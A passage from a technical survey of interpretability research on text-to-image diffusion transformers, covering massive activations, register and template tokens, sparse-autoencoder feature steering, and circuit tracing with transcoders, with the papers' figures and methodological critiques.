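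| Toward "missing", top 300 heads | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Toward "present", top 300 heads | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Random direction, top 300 heads | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Toward "missing", 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The two directions had opposite effects, which is strong evidence that the direction matters. However, a random direction achieved about half the improvement for six objects, so part of the benefit comes from disturbing these keys in any direction. The method by Lv and colleagues, which strengthens attention to all text, reached only 0.20 on the same prompts, so competition with image tokens is unlikely to be the main reason FLUX leaves out objects in crowded scenes.

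In a further test on 100 pictures with missing objects, shifting the key of a missing object's word made that object appear in 70% of cases. Shifting the keys of words for objects already present did so in only 14%, so the effect is mostly specific to the word. Image positions compare their queries with these keys, so the shift may work by drawing more attention to the word. It can also overshoot and produce extra copies of an object.

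### From segmenting a picture to composing one

Good segmentation is weak evidence about how a network composes a picture. The photographs used to test ConceptAttention and *Seg4Diff* already contained the objects, so the network only had to represent them. DINO, an image-recognition network that cannot generate pictures, scored 69.4 on the ImageNet photographs, close to ConceptAttention's 71.0. ConceptAttention's tokens cannot have helped compose a picture, since no other tokens attend to them.

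Even when *Seg4Diff* gave the network an empty prompt, individual padding tokens attended to coherent regions, such as a single object or part of one. Selecting the best-matching regions gave a mean IoU of 54.9 on Pascal VOC, under a different scoring procedure that also counted the background.

Shin and colleagues generated a picture of a bear dancing in the mountains, then copied parts of its attention matrix into a run with an empty prompt. Copying only the weights between image positions largely preserved the bear's geometry, while copying those between text positions had almost no effect. The weights between image positions can therefore maintain a layout without the prompt. But they came from a run in which the text had already influenced the picture, so the test doesn't show where the layout originated.

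Training the attention maps themselves is the most direct way to test whether sharper maps improve composition. *Seg4Diff* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 10,000 images so that the image-to-text attention weights in the ninth block matched object outlines. With training images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, mean IoU on ADE20K rose from 34.2 to 35.2. Generated images also matched COCO captions slightly better, with a CLIP-based score rising from 26.06 to 26.23, but ordinary training on the same images could explain some of this gain. The score for two-dimensional spatial relations fell from 0.244 to 0.230, so the sharper maps did not help the model place objects correctly.

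## Massive activations and register tokens in diffusion transformers

The residual stream of Stable Diffusion 3.5 holds a vector of 2,432 numbers, called channels, at every image position. Their median size is 0.21, but channel 676 is near −44.5 at every position, whatever the picture shows. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines a massive activation as a value whose size is roughly 100 times the median or more. FLUX has massive activations in two channels, 154 (about 41) and 1446 (about −32), where the median size is 0.13.

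A register token is an entire token that carries information about the image in general rather than the content of one patch. Register tokens can also contain very large values, so they are easy to confuse with massive activations.

| Network | Where the large values sit |
|---|---|
| Language models | fixed channels of a few tokens, such as the start token |
| Vision encoders such as DINOv2 | a few patches, mostly in plain background |
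| Diffusion transformers | the same few channels at every image position |

According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), massive activations in language models behave like constants that don't depend on the input, and setting just the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. Gan and colleagues found no comparable values in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### The gate and the timestep

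Each block of a diffusion transformer scales its update by a gate before adding it to the residual stream:

$$z^{k+1} = z^k + \alpha_k \odot F_k(z^k)$$

Here $F_k$ is the block's computation and $\alpha_k$ holds the gate's factor for each channel. In most text-to-image models, the gate depends on both the text and the timestep. The channels where $\alpha_k$ peaks are the same ones that have massive activations.

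In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt and the noise level separately. The massive values hardly changed across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise decreased. The same group had found in 2025 that the value in Stable Diffusion 3 stayed near 150 for all prompts. The evidence linking the massive values to the gate is correlational, since it rests on peaks in matching channels.

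### Why they spoil matching

Researchers often compare two image positions by the cosine similarity of their activations. Suppose the vectors for a dog's ear and a patch of grass are perpendicular and have length 10 outside channel 676. Their cosine similarity would be 0, but with −44.5 in the shared channel it becomes

$$\frac{44.5^2}{44.5^2+10^2} \approx 0.95$$

The ear and the grass now look almost identical.

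Gan and colleagues measured how much massive activations impair matching between pairs of photographs with marked points, such as the same ear on two different cats. Raw FLUX activations matched 29.9% of the points correctly. Applying the block's modulation first, which shrinks the massive channels, raised this to 65.3%, and zeroing the remaining large values raised it to 67.1%. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 57.7%. In a separate comparison, modulation computed from the timestep alone gave 60.9%, while modulation computed from the text alone gave 20.3%, worse than no modulation. Modulation rescales every channel, so some of the gain may come from channels other than the massive ones.

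The team also concluded that massive activations hold little local information, because they vary little across the image relative to their size. This fits Stable Diffusion 3.5 well, where channel 676 has a spread of 0.50, compared with 2.36 for the tenth-largest channel. In FLUX, the two massive channels have spreads of 3.99 and 8.50, compared with 3.16 for the tenth-largest, so they vary more than an ordinary channel in absolute terms, although their large constant component can hide this variation.

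### Fine detail or the whole picture

*Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests what the massive channels do during generation by setting them to zero in the output of one block and running the remaining blocks as usual. In Stable Diffusion 3, this preserved the objects, colors and layout but degraded textures, eyes and hair. The altered picture scored higher than the original about half the time on two automatic measures of prompt match (51% for CLIP and 46% for BLIP, a similar model), but only 3% and 8% of the time on two measures of visual quality.

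Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels had almost no effect. This control is weak because zeroing a value of 150 changes the vector far more than zeroing a value of 0.2. The two quality measures also predict overall human preference and aesthetic appeal, so the evidence for an effect on fine detail in particular comes mostly from the example pictures.

The team used this damage to build a guidance method, which runs the network with and without the massive channels and amplifies the difference. Without classifier-free guidance, the method raised the BLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 66.7 to 76.5 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 57.6 to 80.6 in FLUX. The channels may therefore affect content as well as detail, though sharper objects may simply be easier for BLIP to recognize. When the method was added to classifier-free guidance, the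 BLIP score fell slightly in both models, while both quality measures improved.

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) reached the very different conclusion that massive activations are the main carriers of meaning. They studied two versions of FLUX.1, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. They ranked the channels in each layer by the absolute value of their mean and took the top $k$, instead of setting a threshold. Zeroing these channels at all layers and steps ruined the pictures, while zeroing the same number of bottom-ranked channels had a limited effect.

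To test whether the top channels have a spatial pattern, they then sorted the image positions in pictures from FLUX.2-klein into two groups using only the top 12 channels, and compared the groups with an automatic outline of the main subject. The mean IoU peaked at about 0.5 in layer 10, compared with about 0.2 for the bottom 12 channels. Random channels fell in between.

They also ran two prompts from the same noise and copied the top channels of one run (the source) into the other (the target) in the middle layers at every step. The table gives the DINO similarity (×100) between the results from FLUX.1 "schnell" and each original picture, averaged over 3,515 prompt pairs.

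| Method | Similarity to source | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| Copying at all image positions | 96.3 | 3.1 |
| Copying only within the source's subject mask | 42.4 | 47.5 |
| One prompt that merges both descriptions | 45.4 | 34.2 |

Copying the channels everywhere almost reproduced the source picture, so the channels are close to sufficient for its content. Copying them only in the region of the source's subject combined the two pictures. Copying channels of the text tokens as well didn't help.

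### How far the findings agree

The word "few" covers very different numbers of channels in these experiments.

| Experiment | Channels | Where | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 of 1,536 | one block | detail lost, content kept |
| Zeroing, five models | top $k$, varied | all layers and steps | pictures ruined |
| Copying, FLUX.1 "schnell" | 1,024 of 3,072 | middle layers, all steps | content transferred |

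Even if a third of the channels carry a picture's content, the one or two truly massive ones may not. Turri and colleagues compared their transfer with blending the two runs and with merging the prompts, but copying 1,024 other channels would be a fairer test of their claim. Copying only channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX would address the dispute more directly.

Zeroing a channel after a single block may also understate its role, because later blocks can write to it again. The 2025 result therefore doesn't rule out an effect on image content if the channel were zeroed after every block.

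The massive values can follow a spatial pattern even though text hardly affects their size. A channel can have the same average for "a cat" and "a castle" and still be slightly higher on the subject in both pictures. Gan and colleagues accept this in the 2026 paper, where they found structured maps in the massive channels. Their newer method for matching keeps these maps but rescales them so that they don't dominate. Their newer guidance method leaves the massive values nearly intact at the noisy steps, to protect the overall structure, and suppresses them only later.

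The two groups still disagree on whether massive activations carry the meaning of the prompt. The evidence suggests that the one or two largest channels affect image quality and that a much larger set of channels affects content.

### Registers in pixel-space transformers

In vision encoders, the tokens for some background patches have vectors with an unusually high norm, or length. The usual remedy is to add registers, a few learned tokens that belong to no patch, and the high norms then move to them. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) finds that registers represent visual concepts, while high-norm patch tokens represent mostly structure or texture.

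In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) looked for such outliers in diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet, including models that work directly on pixels without an autoencoder, and found none among the patches. This is consistent with massive activations, because a channel that is huge at every position makes every patch's norm large, so no single patch stands out.

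When they added registers anyway, high norms appeared inside the registers. They attribute this to the loss, which depends on the output at every patch but not at the registers, so only the registers are free for other uses. Among models with the same basic design, the effect on FID (lower is better) depended on how the model represented images.

| Image representation | Without registers | With registers |
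|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 | 5.30 |
| Ordinary autoencoder latents | 7.20 | 7.17 |
| DINOv2 features | 9.40 | 10.12 |

Pixel-space models had the noisiest internal activations. Registers made these smoother, especially at high noise levels, which may explain why they helped most there.

Classifiers trained on each register to recognize what the image showed ranged in accuracy from about 2% to about 90%. The registers with the highest norms had the lowest accuracy, so they seem to absorb large values without representing the image. Other registers had moderate norms and attended to distinct regions, such as a bird or the jungle behind it.

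Registers helped only when they were added after the first four of 12 layers. After 120 epochs of training, FID was 6.45 with registers in the later layers, 11.9 with registers in all layers and 11.1 with none. The team suspects that the early layers contain too little semantic information for registers to collect.

Some models already have tokens that work this way. JiT, a pixel-space transformer, adds copies of the class label to its sequence, and these developed the same mixture of high-norm tokens and tokens that carry general information about the image. Most of their benefit came from the extra tokens rather than the label, since FID was 4.80 with no extra tokens, 3.80 with plain registers, and 3.71 with label tokens.

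A standard JiT model cannot generate properly when these tokens are removed. The team therefore trained one with the tokens missing 3% of the time, so that it could generate with or without them. Amplifying the difference between its predictions with and without the tokens, on top of classifier-free guidance, lowered FID from 3.71 to 3.32. When models were trained separately without class labels, the one with registers produced similar content but more coherent objects.

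Large text-to-image models have no added registers, but some text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and FLUX have very high norms. A few image tokens in FLUX do too, though only in earlier layers. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest, based only on their norms, that the text tokens serve as registers.

### Template words as stores of meaning

Qwen-Image encodes prompts with a chat model, whose template wraps each prompt in fixed text. Five template tokens reach the denoising network after the prompt, including a marker that ends the user's turn and one that opens the assistant's. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these five tokens receive 76% of the attention that image tokens give to text on short prompts. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, the share falls to 29%, but each template token still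 gets about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

The template tokens contain little information about the prompt at input. Replacing them with the template tokens from another prompt left the object in the image unchanged. Replacing them with an average over 100 prompts gave images with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, although a few changed drastically when generated without guidance.

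Li and colleagues got a different result when they intervened inside the network. They ran a version of the model for a single denoising step with the prompt "An apple" and stopped the template tokens from attending to other tokens, one block after another. Cutting off their attention to the prompt had little effect, but cutting off their attention to the image made the apple disappear within the first two blocks. The team concludes that meaning passes from the prompt to the image in the first block, from the image to the template tokens in the second, and back to the image in later ones.

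They also copied queries, keys and values from a run for "A banana", one attention head at a time. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, copying about 18% of the 1,440 heads was enough to turn the apple into a banana. When they started with the heads that attended most, the banana did not transfer, and the picture drifted toward a human portrait, which the model also draws for an empty prompt.

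This swap is weaker evidence for the template tokens' role than it appears, because it also copied the image tokens' queries, keys and values. When Li and colleagues swapped only the template tokens' states, the picture changed drastically once a fraction of the blocks were affected, but no banana appeared. Swapping only the prompt tokens' states left the apple almost unchanged until nearly all blocks were affected. The network therefore needs suitable template states to keep drawing the apple, but these states are not enough to specify a banana. The team acknowledges that part of the object's meaning remains in the prompt tokens and especially in the image tokens.

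Removing whole heads during the last 80% of steps also had mixed effects. The unaltered model scored 76.1 on a test of whether the right objects appear. It scored 75.5 without the 288 heads that attended most to the prompt, and 69.6 without the 288 that attended most to the template. Removing 288 random heads lowered the score much further, to 51.3, probably because they included many heads that connect image positions.

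Template tokens also receive most of the attention to text in FLUX.2 (92%) and Krea-2-Turbo (67%). Wu and Summa studied Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) and argue that tokens with unusually high attention are not essential for matching the prompt. Both results could be right, since those two models have no chat template. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) says it is unclear how far such findings carry over between architectures.

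### Consequences for other methods

Many interpretability measures, including cosine similarity and squared reconstruction error, treat all channels alike, so massive channels can dominate the result. In squared error, for example, a 10% error on a value of 44.5 counts about as much as an error of 1 in each of 20 ordinary channels. Rescaling each channel by its usual spread avoids this problem. To test what a massive channel contributes, one could replace it with its average over the image, which would remove its spatial pattern but keep the large constant that later layers were trained with.

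Attention maps for the prompt's words don't show information that reaches the image through template tokens, just as they don't show what FLUX stores in its padding tokens. Swapping tokens before they enter the network can't reveal the template tokens' role either, because those tokens acquire their content inside the network.

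## Sparse features in diffusion transformers as controls

A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines when a feature is active, but steering uses only the feature's decoder vector. A feature can therefore be active on every hat and still fail to produce a hat when someone adds its vector elsewhere.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured this gap in language models. For each feature, the study listed the words that the feature's vector would promote if it went straight to the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating words that are on this list. Its output score measures how much adding the feature raises the probability of a listed word. In two sizes of the Gemma 2 model, few features scored high on both. High input scores occurred mostly in the first half of the layers, and high output scores mostly in the last third. One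 feature active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

### Learned and stored dictionaries for FLUX

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the residual stream of FLUX.1 "schnell", mostly at layer 18, using one-step generations. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead (almost never active), even when the autoencoder explained over 60% of the variance. Most of the variance lay in a few dozen directions, many aligned with single channels, which is consistent with the massive activations found in FLUX. Rescaling the activations so that every principal component had the same variance reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

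They also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary without learning any vectors. It goes through the training data and tries to reconstruct each activation from a few vectors already in the dictionary. If the error is too large, it adds the activation itself to the dictionary. This takes minutes, and each entry can be traced back to the image patch it came from. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the autoencoders did.

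To label features automatically, Shabalin and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash images with a feature's active areas painted blue and asked for a shared description. Gemini then judged whether individual images fitted the description. Autoencoder and ITDA features scored about equally well on this test. Neurons generally scored lower, although a few scored extremely high. On visual inspection, ITDA entries mostly stood for colors, textures or regions, while autoencoder features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. A color label can pass the test as easily as an object label, but it is less useful to someone who wants to add an object such as a hat.

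Adding a feature's vector to a region of the image often had the effect its label suggested, but only with a related prompt. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but did nothing for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Steering at all seven steps instead of the first five caused visible artifacts. The proposed explanation is that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it fits what earlier layers have already produced. The evidence is example pictures, so it doesn't show how often a well-labeled feature fails.

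### Giving the autoencoder the timestep

Those FLUX dictionaries cover only pure noise. *TIDE* trains one autoencoder per layer of PixArt-α for all noise levels, and adjusts each activation $x$ to the timestep first:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network, initialized with PixArt-α's own modulation weights, computes the scale and shift, so the autoencoder doesn't need features to represent the overall change in activations as the noise decreases. The method trains the autoencoder on a random sixteenth of the image tokens. The table gives reconstruction results on new images, averaged over 28 layers.

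| Autoencoder | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain, sampled tokens | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With timestep | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| With timestep, sampled tokens | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

The timestep lowers the squared error by almost a fifth, but most of the gain in cosine similarity comes from sampling tokens. When reconstructed activations replaced the real ones during generation, FID rose from 7.30 to 7.45, and to 7.93 with a plain autoencoder. This advantage depends on the layer, and at block 27 of 28, which the paper recommends, the plain autoencoder had the better FID (7.34 against 7.64).

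*TIDE* offers less evidence of control. Changing features in PixArt-α's second-to-last block removed Rococo ornament, aged a face and rotated a building, but the paper only shows examples of these edits. Its one measured edit, removing unsafe content, lowered the rate of unsafe images from 17.8% to 0.64% while FID rose from 16.4 to 19.7. The baseline is Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net, so this result provides little evidence about diffusion transformers.

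### Looking up a feature by its image patches

A dictionary of 18,432 features is hard to use without a way to find the right one. Surkov and colleagues chose features for their RIEBench edits by comparing a source image with a finished target image, but the user of an editing tool doesn't have the target image. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written request instead.

A visual index represents each feature by the patches that activate it most, one from each of 64 different images. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, turns each patch into a vector, and the feature's entry in the index is the average of these vectors, weighted by activation. SigLIP 2 also turns a request such as "red dress" into a vector, and direct retrieval picks the feature whose entry has the highest cosine similarity to that vector.

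Direct retrieval for "red dress" tends to find features for dresses rather than for redness. Suppose the vector for "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for dress and the second for red. A pure dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a pure red feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the dress feature ranks first. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the vector for "dress", (1, 0), which leaves (−0.2, 0.6), and the red feature then ranks first.

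To steer, Xu and colleagues outline the object in the original picture and regenerate it from the same noise and prompt. At every step, they add the chosen feature's vector $\hat u$, scaled to length one, to the image tokens inside the outline:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

$R(t)$ is the typical length of a residual-stream vector at that step, so $\rho = 0.15$ means the push is 15% of that length.

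### Good reconstruction, few usable features

Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, across five layers, five ways of preparing the input and three families of autoencoder. The families were TopK, with $k=64$; L1, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients; and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.

One TopK autoencoder at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. In a sample of its features, only 0.5% were active in enough images to enter an index. Explained variance can be this high with so few features in use partly because the calculation pools all channels, and so counts fixed differences between channels as variance. Suppose one of 1,152 channels always has the value 200 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An autoencoder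 that reproduced only the constant would explain about 97% of the variance without any feature that depends on the image.

Centering, which starts the autoencoder's offset at the average or median activation, increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison. For L1 and JumpReLU, where features were scarce, it enlarged the index by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4 and improved the average edit in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK dictionaries at the layer used for steering were already large, and further growth brought no consistent benefit. On Nitro-1-PixArt, larger indexes tended to go with weaker edits when the three smallest were excluded.

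### A thousand edits

The steering benchmark has 100 requested changes, such as turning a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella, each tested in ten contexts. Half of the contexts don't specify the attribute, and the other half specify a conflicting one. The score is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the request and a crop around the object, while LPIPS measures the change outside the object. The tests used layer 14 of both generators and of SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was trained to imitate. SANA was steered using SANA-Sprint's dictionaries. The table gives the average rise in similarity, multiplied by 1,000.

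| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval, average of 15 dictionaries | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Contrastive retrieval, average | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Contrastive retrieval, best dictionary | 33.4 | 22.6 | 30.0 |
| Activation difference | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| New prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

Contrastive retrieval beat direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons. Color and pattern were fairly easy to change, but an object's state or shape was harder. Compared with direct retrieval, contrastive retrieval reduced the change outside the object for 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt but increased it for all 15 on SANA.

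The paper's headline figure is that a single feature achieves up to 86% of a reference result, which is different from the share of edits that succeed. The reference is the activation difference in the table. To compute it, Xu and colleagues generated a second picture from a prompt describing the finished edit, averaged the activations over the object in each picture, and added the difference as a steering vector. The best dictionaries reach 86% of this reference on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. The averages over all dictionaries are 79%, 82% and 69%, respectively. Compared with generating from the new prompt, the best dictionaries reach 88% on SANA-Sprint, 76% on SANA and 62% on Nitro-1-PixArt. But a new prompt changes much more of the surroundings. On SANA-Sprint, its LPIPS distance outside the object was 0.39, against 0.17 for the best feature.

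### Choosing the strength with the result in view

In one "red dress" edit, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 didn't raise the score but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. This may be because a dress that already looks red can't match "red dress" much better, while the vector's other effects keep growing and attention carries them to positions outside the outline.

The right strength therefore matters. For every case and starting noise, Xu and colleagues generated pictures at ten strengths and reported the one with the highest score, which favors lucky results. If a useless vector moved the score up or down at random by about 0.01 at each strength, independently, the best of ten would show an average gain of about 0.015. The real bias is probably smaller because neighboring strengths give similar pictures, but the benchmark doesn't test a random or mismatched feature, which would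 be needed to measure it. SigLIP 2 also retrieves the feature, selects the strength and scores the result, so the benchmark wouldn't reveal when SigLIP 2 rates an edit higher than people would.

The comparison between direct and contrastive retrieval is more reliable because both methods had the same ten attempts. The activation difference also had ten attempts, so the 86% comes from comparing two best cases. Someone who had to choose the strength in advance would get weaker edits.

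Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared two ways of setting the strength of feature edits, though in SDXL Turbo, which is a U-Net rather than a diffusion transformer. One was a search that generated and scored images on a separate set of prompts. The other used classifiers on stored activations and generated no images. With features chosen by SAeUron's method, objects disappeared from 94% of images with the search and 72% without it. Baker also used the same features for both removing and inserting objects. With the searched strengths, SAeUron's features were the best for removal, but those from Baker's own method were the best for insertion.

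### Which doubts carry over from language models

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways to make Gemma 2 write about a given concept. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the results on the other half. On a scale from 0 to 2, at one layer of the larger model, prompting scored 1.08, adding the average activation difference between texts with and without the concept scored 0.32, and autoencoder features scored 0.19. The low autoencoder score was partly due to the choice of features. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.55, although this also excluded concepts whose features didn't pass the filter. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to labeled texts, also filtered them by output score, and came close to a standard fine-tuning method, but not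 to prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the top activation statistics are not the best ones for steering.

In diffusion transformers too, a feature can be active on a concept without producing it. Xu and colleagues chose the feature most specific to each of ten art styles and reversed it during generation. In SANA-Sprint, this removed Mosaic and Van Gogh from every test picture, but it removed Neon Lines from only 2.5%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, it removed Neon Lines from 90% and Mosaic from 33%. On average, reversing a style's own feature in SANA-Sprint removed the style from 54% of pictures, against 3.5% when they reversed another style's feature, so where the effect occurs, it is specific to the matching feature. They also found a feature that ranked a picture with nudity above one without it 98% of the time,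 on 118 new images, but they didn't test whether changing that feature adds or removes nudity.

The doubt raised by simple baselines partly applies to diffusion transformers. The activation difference beat the best single feature on all three generators, as it beat the autoencoders in *AxBench*. But Xu and colleagues computed a new difference for every picture from an existing target. A fairer comparison would use one fixed vector for "red", averaged over many prompt pairs and reused on new pictures, but their benchmark doesn't include one. It also lacks an editing method that changes the prompt while preserving the layout, as Prompt-to-Prompt does for U-Nets.

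In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) adapted several language-model steering methods to image generators, but so far only to U-Nets. They used about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles to train a small, low-dimensional change to SDXL Turbo's cross-attention activations. The change added spectacles to Simba when applied in the down path and worked best for Jack Sparrow in the up path. Other prompts remained difficult. They also computed a direction from two prompts in a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and transferred it to the original model through a learned mapping. They didn't compare either method with sparse features, so their results don't show which gives better control.

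These studies of diffusion transformers also do not select features by their output effects, the step that helped most in language models. A visual index is based entirely on what activates a feature. To compute an image version of the output score, researchers could add each feature to a few neutral pictures and check whether the results resemble the patches in that feature's index entry. With a one-step generator, each check would take a single run of the network.

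## Tracing circuits through a diffusion transformer

A dictionary of features shows what a layer represents, but not how one feature affects another. If FLUX draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one, the dictionary may contain features for stop signs, red and white without showing which of them made the sign red.

The main obstacle to tracing circuits is the feedforward layer in every block, whose neurons respond nonlinearly. Suppose a neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 2. A feature that adds 1 to this input has no effect if nothing else contributes, but raises the output by 1 if other features already contribute 2. The connection between a sparse autoencoder's feature before the layer and one after it therefore changes from one model input to the next, and it runs through thousands of such neurons.

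Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem in language models by replacing the feedforward layer with a transcoder. As in a sparse autoencoder, each feature has an encoder vector that sets its activation and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. Along the residual stream, an earlier feature contributes to a later one's input by

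$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (\text{its decoder vector} \cdot \text{the later feature's encoder vector})$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. The weights alone can suggest what a feature responds to. In GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature were endings such as "owsky" and "chenko", mostly from Polish surnames. Transcoders seem to be about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

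*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to build attribution graphs, which record how much each active feature contributed to others on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes images as input. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts it to a model that generates images.

### A linear version of FLUX

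Mazur and colleagues worked mainly with FLUX.1 "schnell", which generates a picture in four steps. They trained 32 transcoders, one for text tokens and one for image tokens in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each has 49,152 features and receives the timestep as an extra input. The timestep made little difference for image tokens but mattered for text tokens. Without it, the text transcoder in layer 6 had about twice the error, and the one in layer 12 needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features to reach a similar error.

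At matched sparsity, the transcoders reproduced the feedforward layers' outputs as well as sparse autoencoders did, or slightly better. Replacing all 32 layers at once preserved the pictures' composition but changed textures and small objects. The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals.

To trace one picture more exactly, the team runs the original model once for a given prompt and step, then adds each transcoder's error back as a fixed correction. The team also freezes two other nonlinear parts, the attention weights and the normalization denominators, at their values from this run. With the set of active features also held fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, transcoder errors, the input embeddings and a constant.

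A source feature $s$ contributes to a target feature $f$ by

$$A_{s\to f} = z_s\,w_{s\to f}, \qquad w_{s\to f} = (g\odot \text{gate})^{\top} d_s$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and the gate holds the block's scaling factor for each channel. The gradient $g$ measures how much the target's input would change if the residual stream changed at the source's position. The product $w_{s\to f}$ is called the virtual weight. Unlike the dot product in the language-model formula, it depends on the prompt, because $g$ passes through the frozen attention weights. Those weights also connect text and image tokens, so a text feature can contribute to an image feature.

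Here is an invented example for an image feature that is active on red regions, with the prompt "a white stop sign":

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature for red things, active on "stop sign" | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Text feature for white | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Embeddings and transcoder errors | | | +0.4 |
| Constant | | | −0.2 |
| **Input to the red feature** | | | **+1.0** |

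Since the sum is positive, the red feature is active. If the feature for white had an activation of 6, it would contribute −2.4, the sum would be −0.2, and the red feature would be inactive.

### From ten thousand vertices to three hundred

One backward pass through the linear model gives every source's contribution to a single target. These sources have sources of their own, so the procedure repeats the calculation for the most influential ones, 50 at a time, up to 1,000 passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics card. The procedure assigns the contributions of unexplored features to separate error vertices.

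The resulting graph is still too large to read. For an image feature, it typically has about 10,000 vertices, because the same feature counts separately at every position. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions reduces this to about 900, although positive and negative contributions from different positions can then cancel out. Pruning keeps all error vertices and the features that account for 80% of the influence on the target within each stream (text or image). This leaves about 310 vertices and 16,000 connections. A person then groups similar features and looks for a mechanism that an experiment can test.

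The corrections make the linear model's output match FLUX's on the traced input even if its internal steps are wrong. To check those steps, Mazur and colleagues removed individual features from the original FLUX and measured how other features' inputs changed. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 in graphs for image features and 0.55 in graphs for text features. Ameisen and colleagues found 0.72 in a related test on a language model. The graphs are therefore useful for finding important connections but unreliable for ranking minor ones.

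### The shift from text to image

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four steps and measured how much of the total attribution came from the text stream. They repeated this on FLUX.1 "dev" and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at similar noise levels. The table shows the average text share as a percentage.

| Noise level | FLUX.1 "schnell" | FLUX.1 "dev" | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
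|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| about 0.75 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| about 0.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| about 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

A high text share at the start is unsurprising, since the image tokens contain only noise. Each graph covers a single step, so anything the text added to the latent at earlier steps counts as coming from the image. The 5% text share at the end therefore doesn't measure the prompt's contribution to the whole picture.

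An intervention provides evidence for the shift. The team suppressed a group of text features for cats in 12 prompts, with three starting noises each. Doing this in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while doing it in the last two steps removed it from none. By then, the image tokens evidently contained enough information for the model to finish the cat without these features.

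Stable Diffusion 3.5 relies on text for longer than the two FLUX models. At the lowest noise level, 17% of its attribution still came directly from the text embeddings, compared with about 1% in each FLUX model.

### Context features and suppressors

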